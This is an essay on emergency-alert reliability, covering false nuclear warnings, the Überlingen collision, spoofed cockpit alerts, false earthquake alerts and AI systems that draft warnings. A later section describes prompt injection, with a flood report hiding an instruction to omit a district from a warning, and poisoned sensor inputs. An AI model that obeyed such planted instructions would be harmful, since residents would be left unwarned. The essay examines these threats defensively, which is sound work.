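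On a stricter view, officials should never encourage the public to verify an alert, because any delay causes deaths. The argument is strong where real alerts greatly outnumber forgeries. Suppose there are 1,000 real flash flood alerts for each forged one, and that advice to check first causes one extra death in every ten real alerts. The advice would cause 100 deaths for each forgery it exposed, and very few forged alerts could kill that many people. Simple advice is also easier to remember, and people can follow it without estimating the odds that an alert is real. People on the Washington coast learn that a siren means "go, get to high ground now", as the Ilwaco councillor told OPB.

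But this argument depends on delay being the main danger, and in the Israeli case the main danger was obeying the messages. People who followed every instruction at once would have left the shelters. Israel's authorities told the public to verify suspicious messages through official channels. That was the right advice for those messages, but it would have been wrong for the missile sirens sounding at the same time.

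The public could manage a rule with one exception: people should take cover or move to safety first and check afterwards, but if a message tells them to leave a shelter during an attack, they should stay there until an official source they already know confirms it. Hospitals, schools and other institutions need more than this, because moving people can hurt them and because institutions can decide in advance who will check, whom that person will call and how long everyone else will wait.

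## Independent confirmation and what to do when sources conflict

An alert is easier to trust when an independent source agrees with it. Sources that share data, software, credentials or operators can fail together. Two forecasting models that use the same stuck river gauge will both miss the flood. A faulty update from one vendor can put the wrong evacuation zone on the maps of two neighbouring counties. An intruder with one password may be able to send a false order to phones and post it on the county's website. AI models from different companies can also share errors, because their developers train them on much of the same text, and two models that search the web may find the same mistaken post. If one copy of a model misreads an ambiguous report while drafting an alert, a second copy reviewing the draft will probably misread it the same way.

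### How much a second checker adds

Suppose each of two checkers wrongly confirms a false alert 5% of the time and correctly confirms a real one 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will wrongly confirm the same false alert 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of the time, or 0.25%. If their errors are correlated, the formula is

P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is the error rate and ρ is the correlation, which here runs from 0 (unrelated errors) to 1 (identical errors). With a correlation of 0.3, the result is 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.0475 ≈ 0.017, or about 1.7%. That is nearly seven times the independent figure. One way to picture a correlation of 0.3 is that the second checker simply copies the first in three cases out of ten and works alone in the other seven. If it always copies, both are wrong 5% of the time and the second checker adds nothing.

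Requiring two confirmations also blocks some real warnings. The table compares several rules, using the copying picture for the correlated rows.

| Rule | False alerts confirmed | Real warnings confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 5% | 95% |
| Either of two, independent | 9.8% | 99.8% |
| Both of two, independent | 0.25% | 90% |
| Both of two, correlation 0.3 | 1.7% | 92% |
| Two of three, independent | 0.7% | 99.3% |
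| Two of three, correlation 0.3 | 2.0% | 98% |

Requiring two of three independent checkers to agree works better than relying on one checker on both counts. All three recognise a real warning 85.7% of the time and exactly two do so 13.5% of the time, so the rule confirms about 99.3% of real warnings. But few counties have three separate sources, and if one can't be reached during a storm, the other two must both agree, which confirms only 90% of real warnings. An agency therefore has to decide in advance whether a source that doesn't answer counts as a "no".

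The correlation matters most when false alerts are common. In the invented river town where only 16% of alerts were real, two independent confirmations would raise the probability that an alert was real to about 98.6%. With a correlation of 0.3, they would raise it to only 91%, so a twice-confirmed alert would be false about one time in 11 instead of one in 70. Officials can't detect the correlation from two matching answers, so they will be far too confident if they assume that their checkers are independent.

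### False missile warnings, 1979 to 1983

Nuclear forces have relied on independent confirmation for longer than most institutions. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), run jointly by the United States and Canada, watches for missiles with satellites that detect the heat of a rocket motor and with radars that track the missile itself. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, described this use of two physical effects as a fundamental part of the design. A heat source on the ground may look like a rocket motor in satellite data, but it will not look like a missile on radar.

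The satellites have to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so they also detect many things that aren't launches. In 1979 duty officers held 1,544 routine conferences about harmless readings and equipment changes, and another 78 about detections that might have been threats to North America.

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had accidentally fed a test scenario into the live warning computer. In a memo to President Carter, reproduced in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), defence secretary Harold Brown wrote that officers at other command posts noticed inconsistencies within a minute. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight, but the radars, which were working normally, had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. Brown said officers judged the attack false in under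 six minutes, after fighter aircraft and the president's airborne command post had taken off.

Other accounts are less reassuring. According to a headline on documents published by the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified records, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". Brown wrote that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force, but according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, missile crews received preliminary launch warnings and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown was defending a system he was responsible for, so his timings deserve some caution. The accounts agree that the sensors showed no attack.

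A single faulty computer chip caused the next failure. NORAD constantly sent test messages to other command posts to show that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In May and June 1980, the chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, screens at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles and then 200. SAC's crews started their engines. Twelve minutes after the first false display, screens at the Pentagon showed 200 missiles and then 220 more, all supposedly already landed, according to the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

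SAC and the Pentagon were both reading messages that had passed through the same chip, so their warnings did not independently confirm each other. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and showed no attack. Officers soon doubted the warning because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the command posts' displays showed different attacks. Even so, the alert lasted more than half an hour. The fault returned on 6 June, despite a software change meant to catch it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. According to the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), the official accounts of these events differ in some details.

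On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty near Moscow, had orders to pass the warning up the chain of command, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. He reported it as a false alarm instead. According to Physics Today, his main reason was the small number of missiles, since he expected a real attack to be large enough to cripple the country. He also distrusted the satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing. But the radars could not have detected real missiles until some minutes after launch, so at first the lack of a radar detection was very weak evidence against an attack.

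### How far luck mattered

Petrov and the officers at SAC were helped by errors that looked wrong. Petrov's warning showed five missiles, which was strangely few for a first strike, and SAC's showed 220 missiles that had landed without destroying anything. The 1979 data came from a scenario written to resemble an attack, so its appearance helped much less and officers had to compare it with the sensors. A capable intruder would also try to make a false warning look plausible. An agency that expects bad warnings to look odd is therefore preparing for the ones that are easier to detect.

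In 1979 and 1980, officers recognized the false alerts mainly because independent sensors showed no attack, but it also helped that no real launch happened at the same time. In March 1980 the Soviet Union had launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one of them had triggered a high-level American conference. If that launch had coincided with the chip fault, the satellites would have detected real missiles while SAC's screens showed hundreds. Duty officers held 69 conferences about possible threats in the first half of 1980, or roughly one every two and a half days. If these were spread evenly, the chance of one starting during the 32 minutes of the 3 June alert was a little under 1%. That chance is small for a single alert, but the cumulative chance would grow with every fault that officials left unrepaired.

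Petrov's case depended more on luck. He had only one kind of evidence when he made his decision, and another officer might have trusted it. Even then, a warning from his bunker would not have triggered a launch by itself, because his superiors still had to assess it.

Hart and Goldwater also asked whether officers could have recognised a real attack if stray data had preceded it. After two false alerts in four days, people might have treated the next one as another fault. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* quotes Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, who was disturbed by "complacency" about such alerts.

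The repairs after June 1980 made the separate sources easier to compare. NORAD added a display that let it see, for the first time, what it was sending to other command posts, and it stopped using the attack format for test messages. SAC's duty officer had previously alerted the bomber crews at any sign of attack. Under the new instructions, the officer would usually first compare NORAD's message with data that came directly from the sensors. Hart and Goldwater also recommended that assessing an attack and responding to it remain the jobs of different commands. GAO, the congressional audit agency, thought in 1981 that the changes should prevent a repeat of the June errors, but it found in 1985 that false events of some kind were still occurring.

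Civil agencies can copy the display at little cost. A county that checked its alerts on a test phone in the area would notice a wrong zone or a message it had never sent, as long as the phone did not get its information from the county's own software.

### What a second person can catch

Most alerting authorities can't check satellite data against radar, so they have a second person confirm the alert. After its false missile alert in 2018, Hawaii's agency adopted a two-officer rule for both tests and live alerts. According to the FCC's presentation that January, the agency also required supervisors to be told of drills in advance, prepared a correction message for false alerts, asked its software company to separate tests more clearly from live alerts, and suspended missile drills while it investigated.

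A second officer can catch one person's mistake, like the one in Hawaii, and makes it harder for a disgruntled employee to send an alert alone. A second officer helps much less when both rely on the same bad information, such as a convincing call from someone impersonating the military. One of them should therefore call back on a known number while the other prepares the alert.

Requiring two logins is also weaker protection than requiring two people to approve an alert. The Brazilian intruder apparently used two officers' accounts on the same night, so a platform that required only a second password might still have sent the false alerts. The approvals should come from separate devices, and ideally from people in separate places.

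The rule can delay real warnings when only one officer is available. If a second officer can be reached within five minutes on 95% of nights, a strict rule would delay a real flood warning by longer than that on one night in 20. A county could let a neighbouring county or the state give the second approval, and could let one officer act alone for hazards that arrive within minutes. An attacker might exploit that exception by inventing a fast hazard, so it should cover only instructions that do little harm if the warning is false, such as moving indoors or uphill. Staff can also come to treat a sound rule as a formality, or stop following it altogether. In Zurich in 2002, managers knew that one of the two air traffic controllers on the night shift usually went to rest when traffic was light, and they had tolerated the practice for years.

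### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing cargo aircraft with a crew of two were on converging paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. The one controller responsible for both, in Zurich, was working at two desks and on two radio frequencies while trying to arrange another aircraft's landing. Maintenance work had disabled his main telephone lines and the visual collision warning on his radar.

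Both aircraft carried an onboard collision-avoidance system known as TCAS. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and, when a collision is close, tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. The German accident investigators reconstructed what happened in the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 128 | An automatic alarm alerts controllers in Karlsruhe, who try to ring Zurich but cannot get through |
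| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew continued to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed their own TCAS instruction and descended too. The collision killed all 71 people.

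Either source would probably have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it, but the crews followed different sources and both aircraft descended. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level, as the controller expected. If the Tupolev had climbed, the Boeing would have passed below it.

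The Tupolev's crew had reasons to follow the controller. He had spoken first, repeated himself, and appeared to know about the other aircraft. Their manual forbade manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction, but it also described air traffic control as the basic means of avoiding collisions. The BFU found that the international rules were also incomplete and partly contradictory.

Clearer guidance existed, but it was in an attachment to a letter that pilots were unlikely to read. Eight weeks after the collision, the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, sent governments a letter titled *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), which pointed out that ICAO's 1997 training guidance already told pilots to follow the onboard instruction in a conflict. The letter also described a near-collision over Japan in January 2001, after which Japanese investigators had asked for stronger wording.

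### Why the onboard instruction now wins

The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the British copy of a European regulation, now explicitly requires pilots to follow the onboard instruction immediately, even if it contradicts the controller's, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once pilots report the instruction, the controller must stop trying to change their course until they report that the conflict is over.

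Giving TCAS priority over a controller makes sense even if TCAS is not better in general, because in the last half-minute it coordinates its instructions between the two aircraft and works with fresher information. At Überlingen the controller's radar picture took 12 seconds to update, and he told the Tupolev that the other aircraft was at 36,000 feet when it had already dropped to about 35,600. He also did not know that TCAS had given either crew an instruction.

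Pilots may disregard TCAS if obeying would endanger the aircraft, and warnings about the ground or dangerous wind take priority over it. But they may not disregard it simply because they think the sky looks clear. EASA, the European aviation regulator, has warned crews not to disregard an instruction based on what they see. At night, or at a closing speed of more than 700 knots, a pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft.

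### False cockpit alerts near Washington

A different problem with the rule arose on 1 March 2025, when crews landing at Reagan National Airport near Washington began receiving TCAS alerts about aircraft that did not exist. One pilot reported somebody "diving straight onto us" at about 1,200 feet, according to *Planes receive mysterious false midair collision alerts near Reagan National Airport* (Muntean, 2025). Controllers could see no such aircraft and told another crew that the alerts had been happening all morning. The alerts affected at least a dozen flights between 6 and 10 a.m. (The Washington Times, 2025).

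In a letter published by the US House of Representatives (2025), two senior members of Congress reported ten false instructions to manoeuvre and three abandoned landings in the first week of March. They cited a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) analysis that traced the alerts to counter-drone equipment operated by the Secret Service. FlightGlobal reported that, at a Senate hearing, the FAA's acting head agreed with a senator's account that the Secret Service and the Navy had been testing equipment on the radio band TCAS uses. The Secret Service denied involvement, according to Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*. The FAA's explanation is better supported because it rests on measurements of the radio signals.

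Crews who obeyed were following false instructions, some of which told them to descend when they were already close to the ground. Obeying was still a fairly sound rule, because abandoning a landing is routine, whereas ignoring a true instruction could have destroyed an aircraft. Only a month earlier, a collision near the same airport had killed 67 people. TCAS also has a separate safeguard that limited the harm. According to the training guidance that ICAO circulated, it does not tell crews to descend when they are below about 1,100 feet, and it gives no instructions to manoeuvre below about 1,000 feet. It gets the height from the aircraft's own instruments, so false radio signals about other traffic do not affect these limits.

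The events exposed an assumption behind the rule. TCAS is independent of the controller, but the units in different aircraft all receive signals on the same radio band, so one transmitter can mislead every crew in the area. Alerts from ten aircraft were therefore not ten independent pieces of evidence that anything was there. After the first few alerts, the tower had good reason to think the instructions were false.

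Letting each crew decide would still have been dangerous, since TCAS gives its instruction only 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. The FAA was in a better position to act because it had hours. It could have had the transmitter switched off, or closed the approach until someone found the cause. The British rule also allows crews to switch off the instructions and keep the basic traffic warnings when a procedure for abnormal conditions calls for it. Doing so near Washington would have stopped the false manoeuvres but also removed the last protection against a real collision, so finding the transmitter was the better remedy. In general, people with time to investigate should decide when to suspend a precedence rule, and they should do it between alerts.

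### Precedence rules on the ground

Conflicting evacuation orders can cause the same problem as the two instructions at Überlingen. Suppose a county tells drivers to leave town by the north road, while the state police turn both lanes of that road into a southbound route. Either plan could work alone, but drivers following different plans would meet head-on. The two agencies need to agree beforehand whose traffic instructions take priority. If a conflict arises, the other agency should stop issuing instructions and report what drivers have already done in response to them.

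Some conflicts between sources are about whether the danger exists, rather than how to coordinate a response. For example, a county might order a hospital to evacuate while the river gauge shows falling water. If the hospital always followed the county, it would ignore useful evidence. It could instead prepare its patients to move while one person calls the agency that runs the gauge, with a time limit on the call. The hospital should apply a fixed rule about which source to follow, without further checking, only when there is no time to find out more or when having some people follow each instruction would be more dangerous than having everyone follow either one.

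### Second sources for the public

People at home have no agreed order of sources, and the familiar ones vary a good deal in how independent they are:

| Second source | When it adds real confirmation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Sirens | Another office sounds them on its own information | The same office may control them, and silence may mean a fault |
| Radio | A presenter has spoken to someone who knows about the hazard | The station's equipment may be repeating the alert automatically |
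| Official website | It belongs to another agency with its own instruments | The sender's own page will repeat the sender's mistake |
| Neighbours | They have seen the hazard themselves | They may have read the same alert |
| Direct observation | The hazard is visible from a safe place | Many dangers are invisible until too late |

Direct observation is the most independent source, since no intruder can change the height of a river. It can also be fatal, for example when someone walks to the beach to look for a tsunami. Radio is probably the best general choice when a person is on air. It also helps to ask neighbours how they know, because someone who has seen water over the bridge adds new evidence, while someone who only received the same message doesn't.

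Videos of the hazard look like direct observation but are no longer as trustworthy. In *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*, Beaty (2025) describes how AI-generated clips of giant waves drew millions of views when phones around the Pacific received tsunami alerts on 29 July 2025, after a powerful earthquake off Russia. A neighbour who sincerely reports seeing the wave may have seen only such a clip.

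### Chatbots during the July 2025 tsunami warnings

Some people checked those alerts with AI tools. The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025) reports that Grok, the chatbot on X, repeatedly told users that Hawaii's tsunami warning had been cancelled when it was still in force, and that it cited sources incorrectly. Users reported similar mistakes in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and Slashdot reported that one critic called a Google answer "dangerously wrong". The danger passed without major damage. These reports show that the errors happened, but they give no error rate because nobody counted the correct answers.

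More general tests give some idea of how often such tools were wrong. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) found that 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 20% of the time. An analysis for The New York Times found that Google's AI Overviews were about 90% accurate, according to *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026). Neither figure measures answers during an emergency, and companies have since released much stronger models.

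In the earlier flood example, checking first stops being worthwhile if the check wrongly dismisses more than about one real flood in 190. A chatbot that is right 99% of the time could therefore still be a bad reason to stay at home, if its mistakes were false cancellations.

A stronger model cannot fully solve the problem, because little may have been published in the first minutes of an emergency. The model might find an old cancellation, a rumour or a page about another coast. The fact-checking organisation Full Fact found a chatbot offering fake news articles as evidence for a false claim. A second chatbot would help only if it used different sources, and a user usually can't tell from two confident answers whether it did.

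Grok had no tide gauge or seismometer, so it could only repeat, correctly or not, what others had published. Someone in Hawaii who had reached high ground that evening and then read on X that the warning was over should have stayed there until the weather service or the county cancelled it. A chatbot can still help a user find the weather service's warning page, as long as the user opens the page and checks its date and area.

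## AI systems that write, recommend or send warnings

A chatbot can mislead the people who ask it about a warning, but an AI system inside an emergency office can mislead everyone who receives the warning, because the alert goes out under the county's name and through its genuine channels. For now, most AI products for emergency offices help prepare warnings, and people or simple rule-based programs send them. The main exception is earthquake alerts, which machines send without anyone's approval.

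### What AI does in alerting today

*AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, a survey for RAND by Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026), lists 1,179 AI products from 717 American companies that emergency managers could use. Of these, 516 are for watching hazards and sharing information, 131 are for public alerts and guidance, and 37 are for decisions such as whether to evacuate. Some products appear in more than one group.

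| Step | What current products do |
|---|---|
| Detection | Spot smoke in camera images, forecast floods, find signs of an emergency in social media posts |
| Drafting | Write and shorten alert texts |
| Translation | Turn an alert into dozens of languages |
| Targeting | Help choose the zones that should receive an alert |
| Recommending | Predict how a fire or flood will spread, so that officials can decide whom to move and when |
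| Sending | Mostly follow fixed rules or wait for a person |

Some products both prepare and send warnings. One type automatically captures government alerts and rebroadcasts them in several languages with a synthetic voice. A mistranslation would occur after an official had approved the alert and the gateway had checked it.

These counts cover products that companies sell, and many counties have none of them. In a 2025 survey that Jensen and colleagues cite, only 11% of local and state emergency offices had AI of their own. Use will probably grow, since 79% of state agencies in another survey wanted AI they did not yet have. The researchers relied mostly on public information and did not test the products.

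They found that about 78% of the products need a continuous internet connection and that 68% of the companies do not advertise round-the-clock technical help, which is worrying for tools that have to work during a disaster. A county that drafts its alerts with AI therefore still needs staff who can write and send one by hand. Fewer than 1% of the products came with a claim to follow either of the two main standards for managing AI responsibly.

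Austin, Texas, has paid for research on a chatbot that would give emergency guidance in several languages. According to Texas Connect's *AI to the rescue?*, University of Texas researchers ran AI-written and human-written advertisements about emergency preparedness on Facebook in February 2025. The AI-written ones caused more concern, and people often found them more credible. AI writing could make true warnings more credible, but presumably false ones too. The software struggled to translate regional variations and words that have no English equivalent.

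### Earthquake alerts that nobody approves

Earthquake warning systems detect the first, weaker waves near the source and send alerts that can arrive before the stronger waves. In the April 2025 earthquake near Istanbul, Google's Android system issued its first alert about seven seconds after the earthquake began and enlarged the warned area seven seconds later. Wang and colleagues reported that some people had more than a minute before the strongest shaking. Cal OES's *California Earthquake Early Warning Business Plan Update* (2026) reports alert delays as short as half a second during a 2025 earthquake near Julian, California.

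In June 2026 ShakeAlert, the American earthquake warning system, warned more than a million people of a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in northern California (CBS News, *Northern California 5.6 magnitude earthquake prompts ShakeAlerts for over 1 million people*, 2026). Android alerts also cover countries with no system of their own, such as Venezuela (Boone and Rodriguez, *What to know about earthquake early warning systems*, 2026).

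Waiting for human approval would defeat the purpose of an earthquake alert. Strong shaking travels roughly two miles a second, so if an official took 30 seconds to approve an alert, the shaking would already have reached everyone within about 60 miles of the epicenter. According to ShakeAlert, staff review its messages for earthquakes of magnitude 4.0 or more, but only before posting them on a government website.

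### False earthquake alerts

Shortly after eight in the morning on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. According to ShakeAlert's summary (2025), the alert went out over the WEA system, which carries earthquake alerts when the estimated magnitude is at least 5.0. People in the San Francisco Bay Area also received a warning, according to FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website*. The warning told people to "drop, cover and hold on". KQED reported that at least one television station covered the earthquake as news, so anyone who checked the alert against that station's coverage would have found false confirmation.

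USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) explains how five seismic stations appeared to support a false earthquake alert. Three produced false readings because of faulty communications between Reno and the processing centres, a fourth had a broken seismometer, and a fifth, in a city, picked up local noise.

The readings from the three stations that shared a communications fault were not independent. Suppose that each of five stations has a one in 1,000 chance of sending a false reading in a given minute. If their faults are independent, the probability that all five do so in the same minute is one in 1,000 trillion. If three of them share a single fault that is equally rare, the software still counts five stations, but it takes only that fault and one at each of the other two stations to make all five readings false. The probability rises to one in a billion,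 which is a million times higher.

ShakeAlert's safeguards against such signals were insufficient. After the false alert, operators temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations, according to a news account in the AI Incident Database. The precaution was sensible, but it left fewer instruments to detect a real earthquake there. In January 2026 USGS was still working on changes to how the software recognises false triggers.

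In February 2025, Google's Android system similarly warned people in Brazil of an earthquake that had not happened. Google apologised and switched the service off there while it investigated.

Other false alerts have begun with a real earthquake and a wildly wrong estimate of its size. In August 2026 a private institute in Chengdu warned of a magnitude 7.7 earthquake in Sichuan, China, when the true figure was 4.7. Global Times' *False alarm* (2026) gives the institute's account of its estimates:

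| Seconds after the earthquake | Estimated magnitude |
|---|---|
| 5 | 7.7 |
| 6 | 6.4 |
| 7 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 4.1 |
| 16 | 3.9 |

Waiting two more seconds would have prevented the panic, but it would also have widened the area that gets no warning by about four miles in every direction, which could lead to more deaths in a real magnitude 7.7 earthquake. Early estimates can also be too low. When a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck off northern California in December 2024, ShakeAlert first estimated its magnitude at only 5.6, 15 seconds after the earthquake began, according to *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance*.

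On 16 October 2026, Japan's earthquake warning system forecast a magnitude 9.9 earthquake, larger than any on record. The actual earthquake was far smaller, and the alert was withdrawn after eight minutes, according to AsiaOne's *When Japan's earthquake warning system cries wolf* (2026). That is a long time for such a false alert to last, because a real magnitude 9.9 earthquake could cause an enormous tsunami, and people on the coast had good reason to start leaving.

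False earthquake alerts usually do limited harm because the systems send a fixed instruction that takes little effort to follow. But a frightening false alert could still cause some injuries through panic. At least 359 people in Istanbul were injured in the April 2025 earthquake, mainly through panic rather than structural damage, though the shaking itself may have caused that panic.

### Language models that write warnings

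A language model can write any sentence and recommend any action, whereas earthquake software fills in a few numbers. *CrisiText* (Gonella, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) presents about 100,000 warnings for training such models, along with 300,000 deliberately poor versions. The researchers started with descriptions of nearly 18,000 emergencies, most of them from FEMA's archive of alerts and a database of terrorist attacks. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, turned each description into a list of events and then wrote a warning for each event, following expert advice on wording and FEMA's advice on what to do. One poor version suggested using towels to soak up water around the house when heavy rain had saturated the ground.

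Two experts checked 1,000 of the better warnings and found that 38 needed small edits and another five gave wrong advice. At that rate, a county that sent 20 unchecked alerts a year would give wrong advice about once in ten years. If 2,000 authorities did the same, they would send about 200 alerts with wrong advice a year.

General advice can also be wrong for a particular place. One of the better warnings told people in western Washington to move indoors during heavy rain. That is reasonable for most of the region, but the source alert also described a landslide risk around the bluffs at Mukilteo, and someone living below one might be safer elsewhere.

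The researchers then used the warnings to train a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. They tested it on attacks, tornadoes and winter weather, three types of emergency they had left out of its training. In 63% to 74% of comparisons, another language model acting as judge preferred the warnings from a version trained with FEMA's instructions. This suggests that an agency should give the model its official advice for each hazard rather than rely on what the model has already learned.

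None of these tests shows whether a model will describe a real emergency correctly. The automatic scores measured how closely its warnings resembled those written by GPT-4o-mini. Gonella and colleagues acknowledged that they had done little analysis of factual accuracy, and they recommended such tools only as help for human experts. In the preprint of *CrisiText*, Gonella, Campedelli and colleagues (2025) also noted that GPT-4o-mini sometimes inferred steps in an attack when the description lacked detail. They considered this useful for a training set, but in a live warning it could lead to false reports of a second gunman or a closed bridge.

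Much stronger models are now available and would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But a model whose only data on a river comes from one gauge may have no way to detect that the gauge is stuck.

### A pilot that recommends actions

*A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (Lim, 2026) describes a system that combines weather, river and population data into a risk score, then uses a language model to recommend actions to residents, volunteers and city staff. Lim, an engineer at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, tested it on flash floods and heatwaves through simulations, a study with 52 people and a pilot in one municipality.

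The share of people who took the recommended action rose from 41.9% to 79.4%, and the average response time fell from 20.3 minutes to 11.7. These are large improvements, but the comparison was weak because the alert in the baseline simulation said only "Flood risk in your area". A complete warning written by a person might have achieved much of the same gain. The study was also too small to show how often the system would make a rare, dangerous mistake.

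City staff wanted to know who would be responsible for a wrong recommendation, so the system logs each recommendation with the time, model version and data sources. Staff rated their trust in the system at 4.4 out of 5. After a mistake, the city can use the log to find every other recommendation from the same model version or faulty sensor. But logging a recommendation does not make it correct, and staff who trust the system more may check it less.

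### Compromise without a stolen password

The intruder in Brazil apparently needed officers' passwords to send false alerts, but someone may be able to get a false alert from an AI system just by changing its input data. If the system uses river gauges, traffic cameras and public posts, a false reading or a fake video can lead it to write a convincing warning about a flood that does not exist. False data can also hide a real flood by making the river look low. The Nevada alert shows that bad data can cause a false alert even when nobody intends it.

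Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. The model receives both its operator's instructions and the outside material as text, and it can confuse the two. For example, a flood report from the public might contain a sentence telling the model to leave a district out of the warning. If the model followed that instruction, the alert would still come from the right account, with no sign of a break-in. Jensen and colleagues warn that traditional security controls do not address this attack.

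A model can also make errors without an attacker. It may invent a detail to complete a message, such as a shelter that is not open. These errors are hard to spot because the invented detail is written in the same confident style as accurate ones, such as the river level.

The operators may also not know that the model is faulty, because a small emergency office handles too few floods for them to notice a pattern. Suppose a model misses one flood in ten and a county has two floods a year. The first miss would come after five years on average, and staff might then blame the gauge rather than the model.

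A county can look for such faults sooner by testing the model on records of past floods before installing it and after every update. The tests should include cases with missing data, false readings and planted instructions. They will catch common faults but may miss one that appears only in unusual conditions. As a backup, a simple program that does not use the model could alert the duty officer if no draft appears within five minutes of the river passing a set height.

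### What an AI system's signature proves

If a county gives its AI system a private key to sign alerts, the signature on an alert will be valid even if the model misread a gauge or followed a planted instruction. An attacker who can influence the model doesn't need to steal the key, because the system will sign the false alert itself.

The signature may be even weaker evidence that an alert is authorised. A county could legitimately let software send certain warnings, and an alert based on a faulty gauge would then be authorised but false, like one from an official who relied on the same gauge. But if a stranger plants an instruction in a flood report, an alert that carries it out is best treated as unauthorised, because the county gave the system authority to respond to river levels and gave the stranger none. Both alerts would carry the same kind of signature.

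Separate credentials for the AI system are still worthwhile. They let investigators distinguish its alerts from those of human officials and let the gateway block the AI system while officials continue to send alerts. But a signature from the county's AI is not evidence that a flood is coming.

### Restricting what the model can send

Fixed templates are a simple way to limit the damage. The model chooses a hazard, place, time and instruction from lists that officials have approved, and ordinary software assembles the alert. The model then cannot add a hazard or shelter that is not on the lists. Translators can also check every template in advance, which avoids much of the trouble that the Austin researchers had. However, the model can still choose the wrong template, and Hawaii's false missile alert came from a template. Templates also fit unusual emergencies badly, so officials need to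 be able to write alerts themselves.

**Limits on area and severity** would catch some of those wrong choices. A county could let the system warn up to 5,000 people near the river but require a person to approve anything larger. That would have stopped an alert like the one that went to nearly ten million people in Los Angeles County. Alerts for the largest disasters will exceed the limit too, so software should pass them to an official immediately instead of rejecting them. A size limit also would not catch a small alert that sends one neighbourhood the wrong way.

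Lim's system sends messages to no more than 20% of the people at risk during the first two minutes, and to the rest as evidence accumulates. If 10,000 people are at risk, at least 8,000 wait. That delay may be acceptable for a heatwave, but it would be dangerous for a tornado already on the ground.

**Signing outside the model** makes these restrictions harder to bypass. A separate program holds the private key and signs an alert only if it uses an approved template and stays within the limits. The model cannot reach the key or change the rules, so a planted instruction can produce only alerts that the rules allow, though these could include a false flood warning that meets every condition. The program should be simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly, and it should not be another language model that reads the same text.

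### Evidence and human approval

To catch a false warning, a person or a program has to check it against actual conditions. The software could attach the latest gauge readings, their times and a camera image to every draft. It should fetch these directly from the instruments, because the model could invent a river level as well as a shelter. The evidence is most useful when it includes a source that the model did not use. For example, if a gauge wrongly reports high water, a photograph of the low river would expose the error, but a second copy of the reading would seem to confirm the warning.

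Software can use the same evidence to block an alert automatically, for instance when two separate gauges disagree. But gauges also fail in real floods, so a disagreement should go to an official who must decide within a set time.

Lim's system requires human approval for citywide sirens and for opening shelters. It can take other actions without approval when its uncertainty and the potential harm are both low enough and the action stays within limits on reach. The design is sensible in outline, but both measures have a weakness. The system estimates its own uncertainty, so a convincing false input could leave it wrong and confident. It calculates potential harm from the number of people exposed and the severity of the hazard, which leaves out the harm the instruction could do. Sending 50 people down a flooded road might score as low harm because only 50 people are involved.

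Human approval can catch errors that no rule anticipated. It also fits what emergency managers want. *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes workshops whose participants said that AI should supplement human judgement, not replace it, when lives are at stake. But automation bias can turn approval into a formality, so the official should see the instrument readings before the model's explanation. Approval also takes time, and in a small county there may be nobody awake to give it.

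### When a machine should send the warning

The case for full automation is strongest for earthquakes. An alert has only seconds to be useful, a person could not add much information in that time, and following the instruction causes little disruption. Without automation, there would be almost no warnings. The false alerts in Nevada and Brazil justify improving the detection software, but not adding a human approver.

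Automation could also help with some slower hazards. A flash flood might reach a campsite 15 minutes after an upstream gauge detects it. If the duty officer takes five minutes to wake up and read the draft warning, the campers lose a third of their time to escape. Software also works at three in the morning, when a tired official is most likely to make mistakes.

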